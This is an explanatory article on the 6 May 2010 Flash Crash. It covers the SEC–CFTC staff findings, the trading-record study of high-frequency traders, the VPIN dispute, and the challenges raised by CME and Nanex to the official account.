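# The SEC–CFTC report on the 2010 Flash Crash and the disputes over its causes

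## What happened on 6 May 2010 and how the official report explained it

The Flash Crash was a sudden fall and recovery of US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main share indices were already down about 4% from the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered most of that second drop almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, was down nearly 1,000 points; it closed down 348. During the crash, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

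Two federal agencies regulate the markets involved, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. Their staffs completed a first account in twelve days, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The final version, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, is dated 30 September on the CFTC's page for the inquiry, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Both are staff documents, and the Commissions themselves took no view of the findings, although their chairmen praised the final report in a statement that the SEC (2010) issued on 1 October, saying that it "identifies what happened".

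According to the SEC and CFTC staffs, one fund manager used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts in an unsettled market, and other automated traders reacted in ways that turned a large sale into a collapse. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted most of the executive summary. The exchange where the sale took place, a data firm, several academic economists and, later, US prosecutors have disputed parts of the account, each using different data.

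### A nervous market with a thinning order book

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Buyer and seller settle in cash as the index moves, without delivering shares, and on 6 May one contract represented about $55,000 worth of shares. The E-mini trades electronically at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and the June contract alone made up 78% of that day's volume in the dozen busiest US stock-index futures. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to hedge against a fall in the market, because the gain on the futures would offset the loss on the shares.

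The E-mini has a close substitute in the stock market, an exchange-traded fund with the ticker symbol SPY. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of assets, and its own shares trade like a company's. SPY tracks the S&P 500, and 500 of its shares roughly match one E-mini. When their prices diverge, some firms buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. This cross-market arbitrage keeps the prices close, but it also spreads a fall in one market to the other within moments.

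E-mini futures trade through an order book, the exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders, sorted by price. A passive order joins the list. An aggressive order trades immediately against the best-priced order on the other side and, if it is large enough, continues through the next orders at progressively worse prices. Market depth is the quantity waiting in the book. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and in the E-mini it is normally a quarter of an index point, the smallest step the exchange allows. Liquidity is a looser term for how easily someone can trade without moving the price. High trading volume does not guarantee high liquidity, because one contract can change hands twenty times in a minute without anyone new wanting to keep it.

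Many of the passive orders came from high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms whose programs trade very often and hold very small positions for very short times. They had no duty to keep trading because, as the CFTC and SEC staffs pointed out, nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to quote prices on demand.

Greece's debt crisis led to violence in Athens on 5 May, and the cost of insuring against a Greek default rose. At about 1 p.m. on 6 May (times are US Eastern), the euro began to slide against the dollar and the yen. The New York Stock Exchange's automatic slowdowns in trading of individual shares became more frequent than usual. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility, had risen 22.5% since the opening.

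Buy orders waiting in the E-mini fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., and those in SPY fell from about $275 million to $220 million.

### The 75,000-contract sale

At 2:32 a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The sale was larger than all the buy orders then in the order book. A sale that size can still be reasonable because new orders arrive continuously, but its effect would depend on how fast the seller sold and how fast buyers placed new orders.

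The staffs did not name the seller. US commodities law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose such information about individual traders. Reuters had already used an internal exchange document to identify the firm as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas mutual-fund company that managed $74 billion, according to *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?* (Barr, 2010). The firm replied that it had used index futures in the normal running of its funds and that the crash had hurt it too. Its investment chief had earlier said that the firm liked to hedge with futures because they were "very liquid".

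A seller of this size can ask an intermediary to find buyers for the whole block, enter orders by hand, or use a program. Waddell & Reed chose a program, the sell algorithm, and gave it only one target, which was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The staffs stressed that the instruction set no price below which the program should slow down and no minimum time over which to spread the sale.

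In the previous twelve months traders had run only two single-day selling programs of this size or larger in the E-mini, and one of them was also Waddell & Reed's. On that occasion the firm combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the whole sale took about twenty minutes. This comparison is the staffs' best evidence that the method of selling mattered as well as the quantity, but market conditions differed between the two days, and traders were much more nervous on 6 May.

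### From a large sale to a collapse

According to the staffs, three groups initially bought what the algorithm sold: HFTs and other intermediaries, fundamental buyers, and cross-market arbitrageurs. A fundamental buyer or seller is a trader who ends the day with a sizeable net purchase or sale, such as a fund that is hedging. How the staffs sorted accounts into these groups matters a good deal to the later disputes. The arbitrageurs sold SPY or individual shares against the E-minis they bought, which spread the selling to the stock market.

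HFTs built up a net long position of about 3,300 contracts. This was near their usual limit, as the group rarely held more than three or four thousand, long or short. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44 they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the algorithm for the same buyers. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3% in those four minutes.

During the same minutes, HFTs traded nearly 140,000 contracts, which the staffs put at over a third of the market's volume. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives the exchange's own count of market volume as 247,653 contracts for the five minutes from 2:40. The two figures are consistent only if the staffs counted the purchase and the sale in each trade separately.

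This churning fed back into the algorithm, whose only input was volume. The exchange's figures show how much faster the algorithm should have been selling as the afternoon went on. The last column is calculated as 9% of the average volume per minute in each period.

| Period (p.m.) | E-mini contracts traded | 9% of the average minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 2,910 |
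| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 4,460 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 |

So the rule more than tripled the pace of selling within about ten minutes, while the order book was emptying. High volume usually means plenty of buyers in a calm market, but here it increasingly came from traders passing the same contracts among themselves.

Just after 2:45, there were too few fundamental buyers or arbitrageurs to take the HFTs' contracts, and HFTs bought and resold them among themselves, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, HFTs traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but increased their net holdings by only about 200. The E-mini fell another 1.7% in roughly that time and reached its low of 1,056. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, worth about $58 million and equal to less than 1% of the morning's depth.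 SPY still had about a quarter of its morning depth.

According to the staffs' figures, also reprinted by MarketWatch, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts over the whole decline, from 2:32 to 2:45. All fundamental sellers, including the algorithm, sold more than 80,000 net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The selling was about fifteen times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days, and the buying was about ten times its level.

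The algorithm was the largest single seller, though other fundamental sellers accounted for more than half of the total. Excluding its 35,000 contracts, fundamental buyers bought more than fundamental sellers sold. But some of those buyers presumably bought because the price had dropped, so we can't infer from these figures what the market would have done without the algorithm's sale.

### How strong was the feedback?

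The summary describes the loop between volume and selling only in words. A small model, included as an illustration and not part of the staffs' work, shows what must be true for the loop to run out of control.

Suppose that each contract the algorithm sells leads to k contracts of trading in all within the minute, counting the sale itself and every resale that follows from it. Suppose also that everyone else trades B contracts a minute regardless. If the algorithm sells S contracts in one minute, total volume is B + kS, and in the next minute it sells

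S′ = 0.09 × (B + kS).

An extra contract sold in one minute therefore adds 0.09k contracts to the next minute's sales. If nobody resells anything, k is 1, so the extra contract adds 0.09 of a contract in the next minute and 0.0081 in the minute after that, and the effect dies away. Sales grow without limit only if 0.09k is greater than 1, so k must be above about 11. Below that, they settle at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09k) contracts a minute. If B is 15,000, close to the market's actual pace just after 2:30, the algorithm settles at about 1,480 contracts a minute when k is 1, 2,450 when k is 5, and 13,500 when k is 10.

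The 9% rule is therefore stable on its own. It escalates only if other traders recirculate what the algorithm sells, which is why the staffs' explanation depends on the HFTs as well as the algorithm. A true runaway also seems unlikely for more than a short burst. When an algorithm sells 9% of volume, total volume is always roughly eleven times its own sales, so a k above 11 would make nearly every trade in the market a consequence of the algorithm, even though many other funds were selling that afternoon. Amplification short of a runaway is much more plausible, and it could still have multiplied the selling several times over.

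### The five-second pause

A safeguard in CME's trading system, called Stop Logic, interrupted the fall. It is designed to prevent cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, or to buy once it rises to one. In a thin market, one batch of stop sales can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If executing the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points from the current market, the system stops matching orders. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt.

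At 2:45:27 the E-mini fell 12.75 points in half a second as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. In *Flash Crash Conference*, a speech given a year later, CME's chief operating officer, Durkin, said the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, on about 400 contracts from stop orders. The spread jumped from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. At 2:45:28 Stop Logic halted the market for five seconds, to be extended by another five if no order had arrived that could trade within six points of the last price.

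At 2:45:33, after a single pause, the market reopened with 1,753 contracts trading at 1,056.75, slightly above the low. Over the next three minutes the price rose by more than 40 points. The pause function had operated 28 times in CME's stock-index futures since 2007, mostly during the financial crisis. Whether the pause caused the recovery or merely coincided with it is a separate question.

The sell algorithm ran until about 2:51. It sold about 40,000 contracts, more than half its total, after the market hit its low, mostly while prices were rising. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the plunge.

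### The second crisis, in individual shares

While the E-mini recovered, parts of the stock market got worse. The staffs treated this as a second liquidity crisis with a different mechanism, which they reconstructed largely from interviews with a range of large market participants. This evidence is weaker in one respect than the counts of E-mini trades, because it rests on what firms said about their own conduct, but it is also the only direct evidence of why they acted as they did.

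Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond a set threshold. A person then had to decide whether to restart them. At about 2:45 many of these systems paused at once. The people in charge had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much they had already lost and how close they were to their risk limits. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some trades and not others, which could leave a firm that had bought in one place and sold in another with only one of the two trades. Because so many kinds of security were falling together, some feared that a "cataclysmic event" had happened which they hadn't yet heard about.

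These questions were sensible for a single firm, but they caused trouble when so many firms asked them in the same minute. Some quoted wider spreads or offered smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market. Others went back to trading by hand and could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Large dealers that normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings now sent most of them to the exchanges, where those orders competed for the few buyers left.

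In some shares, those orders traded against stub quotes. Market makers, the firms that undertake to quote prices in a share, had to show both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that didn't want to trade could comply by posting stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent and to sell at $100,000, on the assumption that nobody would ever trade at those prices. But many small investors' stop orders turn into market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, once the share price reaches their trigger. When every serious buyer had gone, one cent was the best price left for sellers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had turned upward.

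About 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. About 70% of the securities that fell this far were exchange-traded funds, according to a preliminary count by the CFTC and SEC staffs.

### The lessons the staffs drew

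The final report's first lesson is that, in a stressed market, the automated execution of a large order can trigger extreme price moves, especially if the program does not take price into account. The staffs added that interaction between such programs and other firms' trading algorithms can quickly drain liquidity, and that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in volatile conditions. This wording is a little more careful than the headlines that followed. CNNMoney, for example, reported that a large investor's automated selling had "sparked" the crash.

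The staffs also concluded that one firm's withdrawal from trading may do little harm, but a liquidity crisis can develop if many withdraw together. They thought a pause across the whole market could give traders time to reassess and let programs reset, citing CME's five-second pause as the example. The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading on 6 May because the first threshold was a 10% drop. By the time the final report came out, the SEC had approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, with a five-minute halt after a 10% move within five minutes. It had also approved clearer rules for cancelling trades, because several firms had told the staffs that uncertainty about cancellations made them less willing to trade.

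The staffs also wanted regulators to coordinate their oversight of futures and shares more closely, because selling had spread so quickly from one market to the other. Finally, they reported that traders' doubts about market data had affected their actions, though the staffs did not believe that delays in the data were the primary cause of the crash. They promised to investigate whether any firms' trading practices were slowing the exchanges' systems.

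## Trading records by account: did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

The official figures for HFTs and fundamental sellers depend on records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. The exchange gives these records to the CFTC but not to the public. Four economists with access to them, Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun, wrote the main study of how each type of trader behaved in the crash. Kirilenko and Samadi had been full-time CFTC employees, and Kyle and Tuzun had been contractors there. Kirilenko told a Senate committee that the analysis began within hours of the crash (*Testimony of Andrei Kirilenko*, 2014).

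The SEC and CFTC staffs based part of their narrative on the study's first version, so the study can't count as independent confirmation of their report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues circulated a draft of *The Flash Crash* (2010) in December 2010, revised it in 2011 and 2014, and published it in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017. Their conclusions about HFTs changed over those seven years, though their main numbers stayed much the same.

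### Sorting 15,000 accounts

In the published version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used every regular trade in the June E-mini contract on 3–6 May, from the stock market's opening until fifteen minutes after its close. Each record gives the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and which side initiated the trade. More than 15,000 accounts traded on 6 May.

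Since the E-mini has no official market makers, the economists had to identify intermediaries from their behaviour. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and set three tests using only the three days before the crash:

- The account traded at least 10 contracts on at least one of the days.
- Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume for that day.
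- During the day, its holdings typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where they ended up. (The exact measure is the square root of the average squared gap, taken minute by minute.)

An account trading 10,000 contracts a day could end the day up to about 500 contracts long or short, but during the day its position could typically differ from that closing position by only about 50 contracts.

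About 200 accounts passed. The economists labelled the 16 busiest as HFTs, because the 16th account made far more trades than the 17th, and called the rest market makers. The average HFT traded about 30 times as often as the average market maker. Each account kept its label on 6 May, even if it abandoned its usual habits during the crash. Without this rule, comparing the crash with normal days would be nearly meaningless.

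The remaining accounts were classified separately each day. Fundamental buyers and sellers were those whose net position at the close was at least 15% of their trading volume that day. Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts were small traders, and all others were "opportunistic" traders. On 6 May, the opportunistic group had 5,808 accounts and did 40% of the trading.

These definitions limit what the study can establish about high-frequency trading in general. A very fast firm that bought E-minis and sold shares against them could build up too large a futures position to count as a high-frequency trader, and be classed as opportunistic instead. In an appendix, the economists called the most active accounts in the opportunistic group "High Frequency Arbitragers". The fundamental label is based on the whole of 6 May, so it does not separate a fund with a hedging plan from a trader who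 panicked at 2:44 and sold.

### How much the intermediaries could hold

The 16 HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, long or short, on any of the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Both positions were far smaller than the 75,000 contracts Waddell & Reed's algorithm had to sell.

Economists call this limited risk-bearing capacity. An intermediary who buys from a seller in a hurry bears the risk of a price fall until another buyer arrives, and will accept only a limited amount of that risk. In Huang and Wang's model, staying in the market continuously is costly, so market makers choose to keep their capacity small. A large enough sale exhausts that capacity, and more buyers appear only after the price has dropped far enough to attract them. The model produces a crash without any bad news about the companies involved.

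The trading records fit this model fairly well. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, several times what HFTs and market makers could hold combined. According to totals in the 2014 version of *The Flash Crash*, opportunistic traders bought about 31,400 contracts net in those minutes, which covered more than 90% of the gap. Many of them were probably cross-market arbitrageurs, who offset the risk by selling shares.

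The HFTs' trading rose from about 820,000 contracts a day on the three earlier days to 1,455,000 on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so their share of it fell from 34% to 29%. The 2011 version of *The Flash Crash* estimated that HFTs made money on all four days, with higher profits on 6 May, while the slower intermediaries lost heavily in the crash.

### Did the high-frequency traders behave differently?

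To test for a change in behaviour, the economists measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. Let y(t) be the group's net holdings at second t, Δy(t) the change in those holdings during that second, and Δp(t) the price change in ticks, a tick being a quarter of an index point. They estimated

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t−20) + error.

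The coefficient β₀ is the average number of contracts the group buys in a second when the price rises one tick. The later β's measure its response to price changes from up to twenty seconds earlier, and δ measures how quickly it reduces its holdings.

On 3–5 May, β₀ was about +32 for HFTs and −14 for market makers. HFTs bought in the seconds when prices rose, kept buying for about four seconds, and began to reverse those purchases after about ten. Market makers bought while the price fell and sold while it rose, which is textbook behavior for them.

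The economists then let every coefficient take a different value during the fall (2:32:00 to 2:45:28) and the recovery (2:45:33 to 3:08). For HFTs in the fall, β₀ moved by about one contract, and only one of the 21 price coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount. The HFTs' overall pattern did not change significantly in a joint test, but the market makers' pattern did. In normal trading, market makers bought about 15 contracts in the same second that the price fell a tick. During the crash they bought about one, then sold about 11 in the next second. These changes roughly cancel out over twenty seconds, so the market makers mainly changed their timing, but timing matters a great deal in a market falling this fast.

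The finding of no significant change does not rule out a change in the HFTs' behaviour during the fall. The margin of error on their β₀ for that period is about 14 contracts either way, so the test could have missed a shift of nearly half the normal response. The regression also explains only about 2% of the variation in their second-by-second trading. Their behaviour did change during the recovery, when they sold as prices rose instead of buying. The economists did not claim to have shown cause and effect, because trading and prices affect each other within the same second.

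### Taking the last orders at a price

HFTs' behavior just before the price moved may be more revealing. Economists call a waiting order stale when the market price has moved and the order's owner has not yet changed or cancelled it. A faster trader can then trade against it at the old price, which economists call picking off or sniping.

The 2014 version includes a worked example. Suppose selling has reduced the buy orders at 1,000.00 to the last 100 contracts. HFTs see that the price is about to fall, sell 100 contracts to those buyers, and immediately place orders to buy 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back a quarter-point lower, which at $50 a point earns them a total of $1,250. The slower traders they sold to have bought just before the price fell. If the selling stops, the HFTs try to buy back at 1,000.00, with no gain or loss.

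To look for this in the records, the economists examined each change in the best price and identified who had traded aggressively in the last 100 contracts at the old price and the first 100 at the new one.

| HFTs' share of aggressive volume | All trades | Last 100 contracts before the move | First 100 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises, 3–5 May | 34.0% | 57.7% | 14.8% |
| Price falls, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 55.2% | 15.0% |
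| Price rises, 6 May | 27.0% | 38.9% | 14.8% |
| Price falls, 6 May | 26.3% | 38.7% | 14.6% |

Market makers showed hardly any such pattern. Their share of aggressive selling before a price fall on 3–5 May was 8.6%, compared with 7.5% normally. The test doesn't depend on the one-second timestamps, because the records also preserve the order of trades within each second.

In a post for LSE Business Review, the economists concluded that HFTs are not simply the electronic version of traditional market makers. This seems right for these 16 accounts. But the table also shows that the HFTs' share of those last contracts fell by about a third on 6 May, which complicates the claim that nothing changed that day. In the published article, the economists call the pattern "qualitatively similar" on the two sets of days. In 2014 they had described the same figures as showing "significant changes" in how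 HFTs traded, and noted that opportunistic traders had taken over much of the removal of the last orders.

### How ordinary behaviour can deepen a crash

HFTs could have made the crash worse even if they followed the same rules as on any other day, because the effect of those rules depends on the state of the market. HFTs usually sell soon after they buy. The 2,000 E-mini contracts they sold just before 2:45 on 6 May would have been easy to absorb on 3–5 May, when about 24,000 changed hands in an average four minutes, but by then the order book was emptying. The slower market makers, by contrast, kept what they had bought until after the five-second pause.

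When HFTs take the last orders at a price, the effect is similar. In a calm market, this brings the next price change forward by a few milliseconds, and the change after that is as likely to be up as down. When selling is heavy, prices mostly move down, and each drop comes sooner. Faster drops increase volatility, which empties the next queue of orders more quickly and gives the HFTs another chance to take the last 100 contracts. On 6 May there were about as many of these price changes as in the previous three days combined.

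In the 2014 version, the economists added an effect that develops more slowly. If market makers regularly lose money to faster traders, they will hold less and quote less, so the market will be less able to absorb a shock even before a crisis begins. This is plausible, but the economists could not measure the effect because, they wrote, the CFTC had ended academic access to the data after their first results came out. They also thought other researchers were unlikely ever to check their results.

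The finding that HFTs' behaviour didn't change is evidence that they did nothing unusual, but it doesn't show how far the E-mini would have fallen if they had traded differently. In 2011 the economists argued that HFTs could neither have caused nor prevented the fall without dramatically changing their strategies, because their holdings were so small compared with the selling. That is a good argument against HFTs as the sole cause, but nothing in the study shows how much of the fall was due to them.

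A larger limitation is that the records contain only completed trades. A firm can reduce a market's liquidity by cancelling its waiting orders, and those cancellations don't appear in the data. HFTs could have offered to trade far less while the relationship between their holdings and prices stayed the same. The study also covers only one market, so it doesn't show the arbitrageurs' share sales.

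### How the conclusion changed between versions

In 2011 the economists concluded that HFTs did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling "exacerbated market volatility". By 2014 they argued more specifically that HFTs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. The economists recommended short trading pauses that would start earlier than CME's did, and opposed taxes on trading. Kirilenko gave the Senate committee the same account in May 2014.

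The 2017 abstract says only that the HFTs' trading pattern "did not change when prices fell during the Flash Crash". The conclusions no longer state that the HFTs contributed, and the subtitle no longer includes the word "impact". The article still reports that the HFTs' selling shortly before the pause "coincided with significant additional price declines", which is about as much as trading records alone can support.

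The finding on market makers also changed. In 2011 the economists found no significant change in market makers' strategies while prices fell, but they did find one in the later test, which compared the crash directly with normal trading. Both versions conclude that HFTs did not start the fall, but they differ in how firmly they state that HFTs deepened it. Citing only the 2011 or 2017 version can make the study seem to blame HFTs or clear them.

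### A disputed early warning

The study begins with a large sale and examines how intermediaries coped with it. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that the trouble had begun earlier, as order flow became increasingly "toxic" in the hours and days before the crash. They call order flow toxic when liquidity providers are likely to be trading with people who know more than they do. Providers who keep losing money this way eventually leave the market, and a sale that it could normally absorb may then cause a crash.

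Easley and colleagues' measure is the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, or VPIN. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, 40,000 contracts each in the main case, and estimates how much of each bucket was buying and how much was selling. A bucket's imbalance is the absolute difference between the two, divided by the bucket's size. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 50 buckets, about a normal day's trading. It ranges from 0, when buying and selling are equal in every bucket, to 1, when every bucket is all buying or all selling. Easley and colleagues reported that by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, two minutes before the algorithm started, VPIN had reached its highest level in the history of the E-mini. They proposed a futures contract based on VPIN so that liquidity providers could manage the risk of trading against better-informed traders.

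Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt the measure from the exchange's trade data and could not confirm that it reached a record before the crash. VPIN rose that day from under 0.40 to about 0.53 just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, so a warning set at that level would have gone off about once a month. VPIN reached a record only after the crash. Because its value depends on where the first bucket starts, they tried 400 starting points, and none gave a record before the crash.

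They traced the later peak to the way the original method sorted trades. It treated all the volume in a given minute as buying if the price had risen over that minute and as selling if it had fallen. This makes VPIN rise when trading speeds up, even if buying and selling are no more lopsided than before, because each bucket then covers fewer minutes. If each minute's direction were a coin toss and all minutes were equally busy, the average imbalance would be about 0.20 with 16 minutes to a bucket, about 0.38 with four, and exactly 1 with one. Between 2:40 and 2:55 on 6 May, buckets filled in less than a minute.

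Easley and colleagues had meanwhile adopted a different way of sorting trades, described in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) objected that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". This reply has limited force, because the critics had also tested the newer version and found that it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) also found that VPIN did not improve forecasts of volatility once they accounted for current volume and volatility.

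When the critics kept the sign of each imbalance, so that buying and selling could offset each other, they found that aggressive selling increasingly outweighed aggressive buying from about 1 p.m. until the crash ended. The imbalance rose sharply shortly after 2 p.m., half an hour before the algorithm started. The critics cautioned that such a measure may follow the price too closely to give much independent warning.

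## Challenges from the exchange, Nanex and the seller's own orders

Kirilenko and colleagues took the 75,000-contract sale as given, but other critics doubted that it had set off the crash. They included CME Group (which owns the exchange where the sale took place), the market-data firm Nanex, and two finance professors who obtained records of the seller's trades.

### The exchange's percentages

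In a statement on 1 October 2010, CME Group (2010) called the sale a legitimate hedge, entered in small pieces that adapted to the market, and gave four figures in its defence:

- The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on 6 May.
- They were less than 9% of the volume traded while the program was running.
- In the three and a half minutes before the low, the seller accounted for less than 5% of all sales.
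- The seller sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

CME's figures deserve a check because it had a stake in the outcome. It earns fees on the contracts its customers trade, and the SEC and CFTC staffs had just traced a national market crash to its order book. In the same statement, it urged regulators to make stock exchanges adopt uniform price limits and pauses like its own.

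The 1.3% figure is correct but is a poor measure of pressure on the price, because it compares twenty minutes of selling with a whole day of trading, much of it the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, put the share at about 1.5%, but added that no other account had made so large a sale since the start of the year and that buy orders were already badly depleted. The exchange's figure for the sale's share of volume during those twenty minutes looks slightly low. About 760,000 contracts changed hands between 2:30 and 2:50 by the exchange's own five-minute counts, so the sale was 9 or 10% of volume.

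The third figure is more surprising, since a program aiming for 9% of volume seems to have sold at about half that rate when prices fell fastest. Part of the explanation is that the rule used the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles every minute, a program that follows the rule exactly sells only 4.5% of the current minute's volume.

But the delay probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. For the delay alone to keep the share below 5%, volume would have had to grow by at least 80% a minute, or nearly eightfold over three and a half minutes. The exchange's volume counts rose by only about half from 2:35–2:40 to 2:40–2:45, and by about a tenth in the next five minutes. Unless there was an extraordinary burst of volume within these five-minute periods, the program was also selling more slowly than its target.

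Even at 5% of the roughly 200,000 E-minis traded in those three and a half minutes, the program could have sold up to 10,000 contracts, more than twice the largest position the HFTs held as a group that week. The same estimate implies that the program had already sold at least 25,000 contracts when the steepest stretch began, out of the 35,000 it sold before the low. In the staffs' account, intermediaries first bought from the program until they reached their limits, then sold what they had bought. The weak point in CME's argument is that the program's share of sales in the later stage can't refute a claim about its earlier selling.

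According to CME's fourth figure, the seller sold more than half of its contracts after the low, so those sales could not have caused the fall. The 35,000 contracts it sold before the low were enough to account for the gap between fundamental selling and buying. But other fundamental sellers sold more than that, so removing part of their selling would also have closed the gap.

CME also noted that other traders did not know the total size of the sale. This counts against the idea that they raced to get ahead of a known seller, but it matters less to the staffs' explanation, in which HFTs only had to know that they held more contracts than they wanted.

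### Late quotes and quote stuffing

Nanex first looked for the cause in the stock market. Its analysts found that quotes from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had reached the public data feed up to 24 seconds late, according to Flood's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash*. Nanex said the exchange's computers timestamped each quote only after it had waited in a queue, so old prices looked new.

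Late quotes can send orders to the wrong place. Suppose the best price that buyers will pay for a share has dropped from $40.00 to $39.80, but the public feed still shows an NYSE buyer at $40.00. US rules require brokers to seek the best displayed price, so they send sell orders to the NYSE, even though the $40.00 buyer is no longer there. Sellers' prices on the other exchanges are up to date and look cheaper than the NYSE's late quotes, so buy orders go to those exchanges. According to Benefits Canada, this separation of buyers from sellers drained liquidity from the other exchanges and choked the NYSE's systems.

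Nanex also suspected that someone had caused the delays on purpose. In quote stuffing, a trader sends large numbers of orders and cancels them almost immediately, which can slow an exchange's systems or a rival's. Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, proposed that some HFTs were slowing the NYSE to profit from price differences elsewhere. A CFTC commissioner told Reuters that the agency was reviewing Nanex's data, as Rampton, Younglai and Spicer reported in *"Quote stuffing" a focus in flash crash probe*.

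The exchanges rejected the claim of quote stuffing. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports that an NYSE executive argued it was not really possible, because the exchange has only one best quote however many orders a firm sends, and that a Nasdaq executive said there was "zero evidence" of it. The NYSE argument is weak, since the best quote can change thousands of times and the data feed must carry each change as a new message. Nanex later compared delays in General Electric's quotes on 21 July 2010 with the number of quotes the NYSE was sending, and found that the two moved together. This is good evidence that heavy traffic slows the feed, but it can't show why anyone sent the traffic.

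The official investigation confirmed the delays. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44, public quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, while the average delay on the NYSE's private feeds was 0.008 seconds. The staffs found no evidence that the delays had caused the crash, and the timing supports them, since the E-mini had been falling sharply since 2:41 on a separate exchange in Chicago. Late quotes could still have worsened the second crisis, when firms were pausing their systems partly because they distrusted the data.

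Whether deliberate quote stuffing contributed to the crash is less settled. ForexLive reported that the SEC and CFTC staffs had found it played no role, but they had also promised to keep investigating whether trading practices were slowing the exchanges.

Nanex had another reason to suspect coordination. Someone sold $125 million worth of E-minis at 2:42, and a sale of more than $100 million in exchange-traded funds followed almost immediately. Financial Planning gives the gap first as 25 microseconds and later as 25 milliseconds, a thousand times longer. Light covers only about 7.5 kilometres in 25 microseconds, so nobody in the New York area could have reacted to the Chicago trade that quickly. With 25 milliseconds, an ordinary arbitrageur had plenty of time. The exchange executives explained the gap by pointing out that the fastest new cable could carry a message from Chicago to New York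 and back in 16 milliseconds. Their explanation makes sense only if the gap was 25 milliseconds, in which case it is no evidence of coordination.

### Who was selling aggressively?

After the final report came out, Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading data for the day, and its broker, Barclays Capital, certified that the data were authentic. Nanex then argued that the regulators had blamed the wrong seller. In an analysis quoted by aiCIO, a magazine for institutional investors, Nanex wrote that Waddell & Reed's algorithm was "very well behaved" and stopped completely when prices fell sharply. According to Nanex, other firms bought the algorithm's contracts and then "slammed the market" by selling 2,000 or more at a time, until CME's five-second pause ended the fall.

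Nanex put the start of the crash at 2:42:44, according to a passage reposted on NexusFi, a traders' forum. It argued that at that moment one or more large HFTs reached the limit of what they were willing to hold, and sold. This appears to be the $125 million sale Nanex had identified earlier, since $125 million comes to about 2,270 contracts at $55,000 each.

Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the algorithm belonged to Barclays. Waddell & Reed was not a member of the exchange, so it had to trade through a firm that was. People close to the trade told Flood that the algorithm had handled much larger orders without trouble. The staffs found only two single-day selling programs of this size in the E-mini in a year, so if that account is right, the larger orders must have differed, perhaps by being in another market or spread over several days.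 Hunsader said the data clearly showed the algorithm responding to price. A CFTC spokesman replied that investigators had interviewed both the seller and the broker and were confident of their description.

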